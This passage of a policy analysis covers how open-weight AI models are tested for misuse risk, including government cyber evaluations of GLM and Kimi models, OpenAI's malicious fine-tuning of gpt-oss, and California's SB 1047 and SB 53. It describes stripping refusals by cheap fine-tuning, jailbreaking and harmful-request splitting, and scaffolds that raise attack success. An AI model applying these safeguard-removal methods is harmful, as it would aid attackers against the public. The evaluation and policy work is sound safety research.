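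Leaving GLM-5.2's refusals in place probably had little effect on its exploit development score, since the model didn't refuse in the ten tasks CAISI checked. The more serious gap is that CAISI did not report training the model to get better at these tasks, although its own draft guidelines had suggested fine-tuning.

CAISI did adapt its tests in some smaller ways. It ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, apparently the same one that Z.ai serves to its own users, and checked that compression had not noticeably hurt performance. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answer. Scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt. Since brief formatting instructions made that much difference, a skilled modifier could plausibly make a larger one with a few weeks of work.

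CAISI also used a simple scaffold. For most tests that required tools, this was the standard ReAct agent from Inspect, an open-source testing toolkit. The agent lets a model alternate between reasoning about a task and using a tool. On the hacking puzzles and PortBench, CAISI set a limit of 1 million weighted tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and CAISI gives more weight to the ones the model writes. On ExploitBench, CAISI set a limit of 300 messages per task and used a version of the agent adjusted to match the benchmark's official one.

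In the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI said it controlled scaffolds and budgets to make results comparable. That is sensible for ranking models, but an attacker would design a scaffold around their one model and could spend more than CAISI's budget on attempts. To estimate misuse risk, CAISI could have reported a second score for GLM-5.2 using the best scaffold it could build.

In the capability tests, CAISI switched off the separate filters that normally surround GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, to measure what the models could do. The public gets GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with those filters on, while someone running GLM-5.2 at home has none unless they add them. An open model that scores lower than a closed one in these tests can therefore still be more useful to a criminal.

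Federal testers can wait for the public to modify a released model and then download the modified copies, whereas a developer testing before release has to guess how people will adapt it. CAISI has not made much use of this advantage. It got GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a website where people also share modified models. It could return after three or six months, test the most capable modified copies and publish how much they had improved on the original. Those figures would also help testers forecast how much modification would improve the next model.

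### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: the model first, the weights later

Two models released in the summer of 2026 were available to the public before their weights were published. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one of them, Kimi K3, on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint assessment of the model on 23 July, before the planned release of the weights.

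In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never reached the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest models did so in 20 on average. (CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the same benchmark two weeks earlier, a reminder that small changes in a test can move a score by a few points.)

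The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network in a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Its average results are a poor measure of the danger, since an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. But the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built attack route.

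This assessment has the most useful baseline in the series for deciding whether to release a model, because it compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model then available. Kimi K3 went further on both tests, so publishing its weights would add to the capabilities attackers could already download. But the institutes described the results as preliminary and reported no tests of a fine-tuned version of either model. They also ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted.

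Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and its weights two weeks later, according to NIST. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai wanted to use the interval to test and strengthen its safety controls. Vetted security partners took part, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights, but CAISI didn't publish its assessment until 17 September, almost three weeks after the weights came out. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), from the rival company Anthropic, notes that CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. By then, the finding could no longer influence the release, though it could help defenders prepare.

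GLM-5.3 also gives unusually clear evidence of how much later training can add. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training a developer does after building the base model. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. Z.ai also says cyber ability developed faster than it expected.

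The releases were only two months apart. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench in July. Double that score would be about 43%, slightly above CAISI's result for GPT-5.5, although Z.ai's tests may differ too much from CAISI's for a direct comparison. CAISI's July report was accurate about GLM-5.2 but a poor guide to what its underlying model could become by August.

Z.ai built the model and has expert staff, training data and computing power that few other downstream modifiers could match. A hobbyist with $200 could not be expected to repeat the result, but a government or a large company might partly reproduce it by starting from the weights of GLM-5.2. After this case, it is hard to defend an assessment that makes no allowance for further training.

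### How long the lag is

The UK AISI separately estimated that GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. The model matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. The institute had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. These results suggest that open models are catching up, though more slowly on long attacks than on short tasks.

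The research group Epoch AI estimated a longer gap for GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found it comparable to closed models from six to seven months earlier. These figures do not show that open models fell behind again between June and August, because the two groups used different tests and closed models kept improving as well.

The 2026 estimates range from about four to eight months. NTIA's "policymaking runway" therefore looks about as short as the lowest estimate its commenters gave in 2024, or shorter. These estimates are for the models as published, so good fine-tuning or a better scaffold would shorten the runway further.

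Four months is enough time to warn companies and fix some known flaws, but very little time for an agency to notice a new ability in a closed model, agree on a response and put it into effect. The lag also does not show whether the ability is dangerous, because a model eight months behind could still be enough for a serious attack and one a week behind might add nothing an attacker can use.

### Hosting the models

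Running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented servers with some of Nvidia's most powerful chips. In early 2026, NIST looked for companies to host open-weight models for CAISI's evaluations, with replies due by 10 March. Hansen, a reporter for MeriTalk, wrote that NIST wanted suppliers able to set up newly released models quickly, check that they ran correctly, add capacity at short notice and avoid keeping test data.

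NIST linked the request to the Action Plan, which tasks CAISI with evaluating advanced AI for national security risks. It expected to ask for formal quotations in the second quarter of the 2026 fiscal year and possibly award a contract by the third, which ended in June.

A service like this would help CAISI test a model within days of its release, but none of the requirements that Hansen listed concerned fine-tuning. To retrain a model rather than run it as published, CAISI would need more computing power, suitable training data and people who know how to use them, as well as stricter security for any dangerous version it created.

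### The newer drafts on benchmarks and uplift

NIST has also been writing guidance on the methods behind such evaluations. NIST AI 800-2, its January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks, is written for technical staff at companies and outside evaluators and is meant to make tests more valid, open and repeatable. Much of the draft's advice came from CAISI's work with American developers.

NIST recognised that automated benchmarks cannot serve every purpose of evaluation. It thought they might be most useful when testers lack time, expertise or money, as they often do when a strong model is released without warning. It also asked commenters when other methods would work better. One answer is when a model's weights are open, because a benchmark measures only the version tested and others may modify the model.

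Benchmarks also do not test people using the models. NTIA wanted to compare a model with non-AI technology such as search engines, but CAISI's published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 compare models only with other models. The results show that GLM-5.2 can build parts of a browser exploit, but not how many more amateurs could do so with GLM-5.2 than with a search engine and free security tools.

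The centre's draft on uplift, NIST SP 2400-801, is still open for comment and covers the kind of study that could answer this question. For open-weight models, such a study would work best with at least three groups: one without AI, one with the model as published, and one with a version that testers had fine-tuned and connected to suitable tools. Comparing the last two groups would show how much the modifications add.

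Running a full uplift study on each new model would also be slow. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, about as long as Z.ai took to get from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. Evaluators may therefore have to use benchmarks for each new model and run full uplift studies on only a few, including modified versions in both.

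## OpenAI's test of gpt-oss after harmful fine-tuning

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before publishing them, it trained copies of the larger model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and at hacking, then tested the copies. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment and calls the method malicious fine-tuning. CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models did not test models trained this way.

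Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues thought this was inadequate because a determined attacker will modify the model. Seven months earlier, NIST had advised developers in its second draft to fine-tune models during testing, but it hadn't said how much. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues wrote that testing should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

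OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach the company's "High" level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It also wanted to know whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models in general.

### The attacker and the modified copies

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, access to specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker could do a lot of extra training but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The attacker is much more capable than the hobbyist with $200 in NTIA's report, and is described more specifically than any of the attackers in NIST's draft.

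The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, to produce three modified versions:

- One simply stopped refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities.
- A biology version also trained on specialist material and practised using a web browser, because browsing had raised earlier models' scores on biology tests.
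- A cyber version trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with a command line, standard security tools and a browser. The team blocked websites that contained the solutions.

Testing a version fine-tuned only to stop refusing helps separate refusal from inability, a distinction missing from NIST's draft. The released model scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer them, so the score doesn't measure its ability to answer correctly.

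OpenAI did not fine-tune gpt-oss to speed up AI research, the third danger it tracks. It judged the model to be far from the High capability level in that area and thought modest extra training was unlikely to change this.

### Biology results

OpenAI compared the biology version with human experts, with its own closed model o3, and with three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. These were the main results:

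| Test | Experts' score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating biological threats | about 20% | Higher | Lower | Within the margin of error |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge (multiple choice) | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
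| Errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Lower | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Lower | Lower | Clearly higher |

OpenAI wrote TroubleshootingBench for this study, using 52 procedures that scientists had carried out themselves and that are not online. A model can't have memorised the answers, so its score on this test is probably more trustworthy than its score on the other protocol test.

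SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Majority votes on multiple-choice questions did not help. OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of some biology material in gpt-oss's original training data, and it checked whether this filtering had an effect. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. The filtering therefore achieved little, though this also suggests that attackers might gain little by restoring the material.

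### Cyber results

Fine-tuning made much less difference to hacking ability. On professional-level challenges kept out of training, the cyber version did slightly better than the original, but the gain was within the margin of error. Agarwal and colleagues reported that it scored 3 percentage points below o3. OpenAI also had the models attack five simulated networks, and none of them, including o3, completed an attack without hints.

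Wallace and colleagues gave several reasons. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing helped the model make progress in only 4% of cases, and in 74% it didn't try to browse. Most failures came from weaknesses in general skills, such as judging how long a command would take or persisting with a promising approach, and OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on such skills before the experiment.

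The team tried other methods, including a scaffold that had the model propose several next steps and choose the best. None added more than four points. It then estimated how far an attacker could get by simply trying again, using a formula for the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*<sup>α</sup></sup>

*p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α allows for attempts that fail for the same reason. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. The lower α is, the less each extra attempt adds to the overall chance of success. If *p* were 5%, for example, reaching a 75% chance of success would take about 27 attempts when α is 1 and about 730 when it is 0.5.

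Wallace and colleagues fitted the formula to gpt-oss's scores and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That many attempts might be practical offline, but probably not against a live system that people are watching.

### What each baseline supports

The comparison with o3 helps estimate the absolute level of danger. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a model that is generally weaker than o3 is probably below High too. This is a sounder use of a proxy model than the one in NIST's example.

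But o3 was not far below the line in biology. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, pointed out that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA. OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss therefore relied heavily on how well models find mistakes in laboratory protocols. The fine-tuned model also fell short of experts on TroubleshootingBench, which is some reassurance.

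The o3 comparison is much less useful for judging how much risk openness itself adds. For biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most an attacker could get by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. Ordinary customers could only use o3 with its refusals in place, on servers where OpenAI could suspend their accounts. That service is the fairer baseline for NTIA's first condition, that a risk be greater with open weights than with closed ones, and gpt-oss would probably look riskier compared with it.

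OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models to assess the marginal risk of releasing it. It fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the three rivals, and gave it a browser that they lacked in the main tests. Both choices favoured gpt-oss and so tended to exaggerate that risk. If a fine-tuned gpt-oss only matches an unmodified Kimi K2, it is unlikely to be much better than a fine-tuned Kimi K2. This makes the finding of a small marginal risk more convincing on most of the tests. But gpt-oss had a clear lead on TroubleshootingBench, and the comparison doesn't show whether that lead would shrink or persist if the rivals had the same training.

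OpenAI also ran a more even comparison between the other open models and gpt-oss as released, without a browser. On most biology tests, at least one rival scored about as well or better. The comparison did not show how much the rivals would gain from fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues said they lacked the capacity to fine-tune every comparison model, which is understandable, but fine-tuning just one would have been a valuable check.

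OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss generally stronger. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the study, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. Agarwal and colleagues cited those two models as evidence that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. Because two Chinese companies had published their models' weights first, the apparent marginal risk of gpt-oss fell even though its abilities had not changed.

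### From scores to release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after fine-tuning with the company's best methods. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available. They wrote that the findings "contributed to" the decision to release the model, but did not present the scores as the only reason.

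OpenAI gave more weight than in its earlier releases to how gpt-oss compared with existing models, because it could do little about misuse after release. This reasoning is debatable, since a developer that can't take a model back has at least as much reason to care about how dangerous the model is in absolute terms. Wallace and colleagues partly accepted this point, noting that the baseline for such comparisons rises over time.

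### Outside review and OpenAI's replies

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise the method before the release. It gave them an early draft, details of the training data, and results from a fine-tuned o4-mini. The reviewers made 22 recommendations. Agarwal and colleagues reported that OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent.

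The review did change the experiment. OpenAI added training data on finding errors in protocols, corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated performance, and reported refusals separately from other failures. It rejected three urgent recommendations:

- It did not apply a stronger scaffold to all the tests, because it had already tried one in part and expected little more from it.
- It kept ProtocolQA as part of its criteria, despite a reviewer's concern that the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly, because dropping it would have left a large gap.
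- It did not run a further comparison of refusals in open and closed models. Closed models rarely refused its mostly harmless test questions, so it expected to learn little about real malicious requests.

The first reply is reasonable for cyber, where OpenAI had tried several methods, but weaker for biology, where it had tested little beyond browsing and majority votes.

METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of METR's six urgent recommendations and had partly addressed the sixth, a request for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI first replied that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not disclose them. Outsiders can see that the fine-tuned model scored below experts on particular tests, but not which scores would have stopped the release.

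METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper, and METR did so but said its conclusions stayed the same. The review provided useful technical criticism, but OpenAI made the final judgement about its own product.

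### How far the results reach

OpenAI set itself a demanding test with a budget of more than $1 million, but others may be able to do more. Wallace and colleagues described their training data as fairly small and incomplete. For example, it included many cryptography puzzles but no real software flaws still unknown to the software's makers. The researchers also used simple scaffolds, although earlier research had found that having a model delegate tasks to other agents could improve results.

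OpenAI's test did not cover better-resourced modifiers. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains a model and then publishes the new weights. The start-up may have no bad intentions, but someone with very little money could download its model and misuse it. Z.ai's work on GLM-5.3 later showed how much a well-equipped company can add in cybersecurity. OpenAI's small cyber gains are good evidence about gpt-oss under one team's training, but they only weakly support the general claim that fine-tuning adds little to open models.

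The tests also measured dangerous capabilities only indirectly. A High rating in biology depends on how much a model helps novices, but OpenAI measured how accurately the model answered questions, most of them harmless in themselves. No novices used gpt-oss to plan an experiment or work in a laboratory. Its accuracy could overstate or understate how much it would help them, since people may fail to follow good advice or may succeed by combining mediocre advice with other sources. The simulated networks were also less complex than a real company's systems, although the model's complete failure on them was fairly strong evidence that it could not attack such systems on its own.

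Tools have improved considerably since August 2025. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that better scaffolds could substantially raise the cyber scores, but OpenAI did not add an estimated allowance for this, although NIST's draft had suggested doing so. Testing gpt-oss with the best tools of late 2026 might well produce higher scores. This probably has little effect on marginal risk by now, because an attacker can download much stronger models, such as GLM-5.3.

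### American open-weight releases in 2026

On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for programming and for agents that carry out long tasks. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo solved 65.4% of the tasks on a private software engineering test, compared with 55.3% for the closed model GPT-5.5. Gupta noted in *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that the licence permits fine-tuning. Running Ergo privately takes a server that sells for about $400,000 to $500,000. The attacker OpenAI imagined could afford to buy one, and could also rent one.

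Amazon's announcement gives Ergo's scores in coding, science and office work. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* describes how the company identifies and assesses severe risks from its models, but it is unclear whether Amazon fine-tuned a copy of Ergo for harmful purposes before publishing the weights. It is also unclear whether this kind of test was done on two other American open-weight models that Amazon used for comparison, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

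The answer matters more for a model as capable as Ergo than it did for gpt-oss. OpenAI could point to o3, a stronger model that it had judged to be below High. Ergo beat GPT-5.5 on Amazon's test, and OpenAI had treated even the older GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution. Coding scores don't measure biological ability, so this doesn't show that Ergo is dangerous, but Amazon can't rely on OpenAI's reassuring result. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and that developers would then need new methods, such as ways to stop people from fine-tuning a model for particular tasks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists 16 unsolved problems and describes research on safety tools for open weights as still limited.

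## California's vetoed SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to assess modified copies of them. It dealt more directly than any other US proposal with who should be responsible for a model after someone else modifies it. The bill passed both houses of the legislature in late August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. About a year later, OpenAI voluntarily tested modified copies of gpt-oss.

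The bill targeted "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that an AI model commits with little human oversight. Other harms of similar severity also counted.

### Which copies the bill covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of that computing power, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), so the bill was written mainly for models that did not yet exist.

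Legislators used the term "covered model derivative" for four kinds of copy:

- an unmodified copy;
- a copy that someone has changed without fine-tuning, for example by giving it a search engine;
- a copy that someone has fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations; and
- a copy combined with other software, such as a scaffold.

Anyone who used more computing power than that to fine-tune a covered model, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model and became its developer. For smaller changes, the modifier had no duties and the initial developer remained responsible.

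Curlew is an invented open-weight model whose developer spent $200 million on 2×10^26 operations. At that price, $1 million buys 10^24 operations.

| Change to Curlew | Operations | Cost | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist trains away its refusals | 2×10^20 | $200 | Initial developer |
| A laboratory connects it to its equipment | None | Any | Initial developer |
| A start-up trains it on chemistry | 5×10^24 | $5 million | Initial developer |
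| A company trains it on hacking | 2×10^25 | $20 million | Initial developer |
| A larger company does the same | 4×10^25 | $40 million | The larger company |

At this price, a modifier becomes responsible after spending about $30 million, so the $10 million minimum makes no difference. If computing prices fell by 80%, however, the larger company's run would cost $8 million, and the minimum would keep the company from counting as a developer. Wiener added the minimum in August 2024 to protect small modifiers, but over time it could have left the initial developer responsible for more. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, also understood the rule as leaving responsibility with the original model's developer.

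The table follows the bill's apparent intention because its final wording has a gap. Read literally, the definition of a fine-tuned derivative includes only runs that cost more than $10 million, which leaves out models fine-tuned by hobbyists and start-ups for less. This was probably a drafting mistake. It might not have mattered much, since the bill also required developers to assess the risks of "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning regardless of cost. But a company facing a lawsuit would surely have cited the gap in its defense.

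Under an earlier version of the bill, a copy stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the computing power used to train the original. For Curlew, that limit would be 5×10^25 operations. For a model trained with ten times as much computing power, it would be 5×10^26, about 17 times the final version's fixed limit. The fixed limit therefore favoured the initial developers of the very largest models.

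Several people can also modify a model in turn. If two companies each add 2×10^25 operations to Curlew, the total exceeds the limit but neither company has crossed it. Calvin, a lawyer at one of the groups sponsoring the bill, confirmed in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a modifier would have duties only if it did the full amount of fine-tuning itself. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to stop companies from splitting up their training on purpose.

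### What developers had to test

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and publish a redacted copy. The protocol would have had to include a way of testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and describe in detail how the tests dealt with post-training modifications. The bill defined these modifications broadly, to include giving a model tools or data, removing its safeguards and building it into other software.

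Developers would also have had to consider whether someone could use the model to create another covered model that might enable critical harm. Curlew's developer would therefore have had reason to consider, before release, what a company spending $40 million to modify the model might create, even though that company would be responsible for its own version.

Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add suitable safeguards. The bill would have prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

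For an open-weight model, these rules would have made it hard to rely on refusals that a hobbyist can remove for $200. But legislators did not specify how much fine-tuning the tests should include or how far ahead developers should look. The bill was more specific before the June amendments, when it required developers to include fine-tuning by outside experts trying to bring out dangerous abilities, and to leave a reasonable margin for safety. An ability counted even if it appeared only after such work. The earlier requirement was closer to what OpenAI later did with gpt-oss.

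The bill would also have required developers to consider industry best practice and guidance from NIST and the U.S. AI Safety Institute. They would not have had to follow it, but a company that ignored the institute's advice on elicitation might have had to explain why in court.

### Copies the developer no longer controls

The final bill's shutdown requirement covered training, and models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", but not copies on other people's computers. The bill also required developers to secure derivatives against theft and unsafe modification, and to report incidents involving derivatives, only when the developer controlled them.

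The final text of SB 1047 made clear that developers did not have to be able to shut down models outside their control, but this took several amendments. In the June version, the word "controlled" applied only to derivatives. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in open-source AI companies, argued that developers would therefore have to be able to shut down every covered model, wherever it was. The wording partly supported this objection, although an unmodified copy already counted as a derivative. In reply to a similar complaint from Congress, Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that the duty ended once a model had left the developer's possession, for example through open release.

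Separately, the bill would have required companies that run large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. Such a shutdown could have reached some modified copies on rented servers, but not a copy on a hobbyist's own machine.

SB 1047's limit on the shutdown requirement did not apply to the decision to release a model. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described liability as applying to models that developers "directly control", but the bill's text was broader. A developer that published weights despite an unreasonable risk from modified copies would have broken the law, even though other people controlled those copies.

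The state attorney general could have sued a developer for violating the bill. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and up to 30% for later violations. For Curlew, those maximums would be $20 million and $60 million. A court could also have awarded damages. A developer could not have used a licence to pass this liability on to the people who downloaded the weights, because the bill made such terms void.

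### Public information as a baseline

Early versions of the bill counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". This test resembles NTIA's concept of marginal risk, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought it excluded too many harms. In the committee's example, the developer of a robot that went on a stabbing spree might escape the law because the attacker could have picked up a knife instead.

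The final version had a narrower exclusion, for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Calvin explained that it would not apply to a model that pieced together a bioweapon from obscure virology papers, even though the papers were public. The exclusion also covered only information, so it would not apply to a model that carried out a cyberattack by itself.

"Elsewhere" meant sources other than covered models and their derivatives. If the only other source of a dangerous answer was a rival's covered open-weight model, the answer did not count as public. This partly avoided the rising baseline problem raised by NTIA, since developers could not automatically justify each large release by pointing to the last one. But smaller models still counted as public sources. It is also unclear whether a covered model's answer would have counted as public once someone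 had posted it on a website, a difficulty the committee had noticed in June.

A second exclusion covered harm caused by a model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to the harm. If someone added Curlew to a hacking program to translate the program's menus, Curlew's developer would not be responsible for what the program did.

### The dispute over unknown changes

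The main objection from supporters of open models was that nobody can guarantee how others will use published weights. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) compared the initial developer to the maker of a word processor, who cannot promise that no one will use it to write a ransom note. They thought developers would find it "difficult if not impossible" to responsibly certify a model's safety, and were particularly concerned about derivatives.

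Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, predicted in 2024 that the bill would lead developers to stop releasing open models. She also cited NTIA's advice against restricting open weights. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, opponents feared that companies such as Meta would close off their models, leaving start-ups that could not afford to train their own without models to build on.

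The Assembly committee strongly supported the bill but doubted that developers could comply. It pointed out that the initial developer would have to guarantee a model's safety even after fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the original computing power, and wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, while a model's behaviour can start to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000. For a model just above the threshold with the same amount of training text, the limit would allow roughly 3.9 trillion tokens of fine-tuning, nearly 20 million times the amount that can start to change a model's behaviour.

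Wiener and the sponsors replied mainly by amending the bill. Apart from the $10 million minimum, they made two important changes in August 2024. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance", and would be responsible only for harm their model caused or materially enabled.

The minimum helped small modifiers but not the initial developer. The change to reasonable care addressed the developer's problem much better. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider the quality of its safety protocol, how well it had followed the protocol, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those for similarly powerful models. None of these factors was conclusive, but a developer that had fine-tuned its own model thoroughly and found little danger would have had a good defence if someone discovered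 an unexpected technique three years later. This amendment came a week after the letter from Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, and it addressed much of their complaint about having to certify the impossible.

Many modifications are also predictable, and a developer can try removing a model's refusals before release. The comparison with a word processor doesn't work well for a model that becomes dangerous once its refusals are removed. A word processor adds almost nothing to a criminal's ability to write a ransom note, whereas the bill concerned models that materially enable mass casualties or enormous damage.

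The amendment on material enablement would have protected open developers less than it seemed to. Calvin's example of a case where it would apply was an attacker who could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. Few attackers have $100 million to spend on training, so the published weights would nearly always have helped.

The hardest cases are tools that appear after release and expensive fine-tuning that teaches a model new skills. The bill would have made the initial developer responsible for both, without guidance on how much to spend on testing for them. The developer would also have had to re-evaluate its safeguards every year, which is of little use for copies it can no longer change.

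Lofgren was therefore right that the bill would affect cautious companies, but she overstated the effect. The initial developer would have been liable for someone else's misuse only if it had broken one of its own duties. The bill also applied only to models larger than those NTIA had been able to study. It would probably have discouraged some open releases, as it was intended to do for models that could enable mass casualties after cheap fine-tuning.

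### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost. He warned that this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also said the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so put strict standards on even basic uses of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

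Newsom did not mention open weights, open-source software, fine-tuning or derivatives. His veto therefore did not settle the dispute over modified copies, and there is no good reason to read it as a finding that initial developers should not be responsible for them. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and a year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53.

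Newsom's point about small models is still relevant to open weights. Evo, the biology model that someone fine-tuned on viral data, was far too small for the bill to cover. The bill's fine-tuning rule would not have covered the modified version either, because the rule applied only to models fine-tuned from covered models.

Newsom's point about high-risk settings is harder to apply to open-weight models, because the developer usually can't tell whether a hospital or a power station is using the model.

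## California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Senator Wiener wrote both bills, but SB 53 is much narrower. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to follow what they publish. It does not prohibit the release of any model, however dangerous, and it omits SB 1047's rules on modified copies.

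The new approach came from a working group that Newsom convened after the veto. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill was "light-touch" and did not prescribe particular standards for developers' plans. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* that because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state lets them design their own practices and gives officials ways to check their claims. This gives developers of open-weight models considerable say in how far they consider what other people may do with the weights.

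### Whom the law covers and what they owe

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or started to train a frontier model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

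| Duty | Smaller frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
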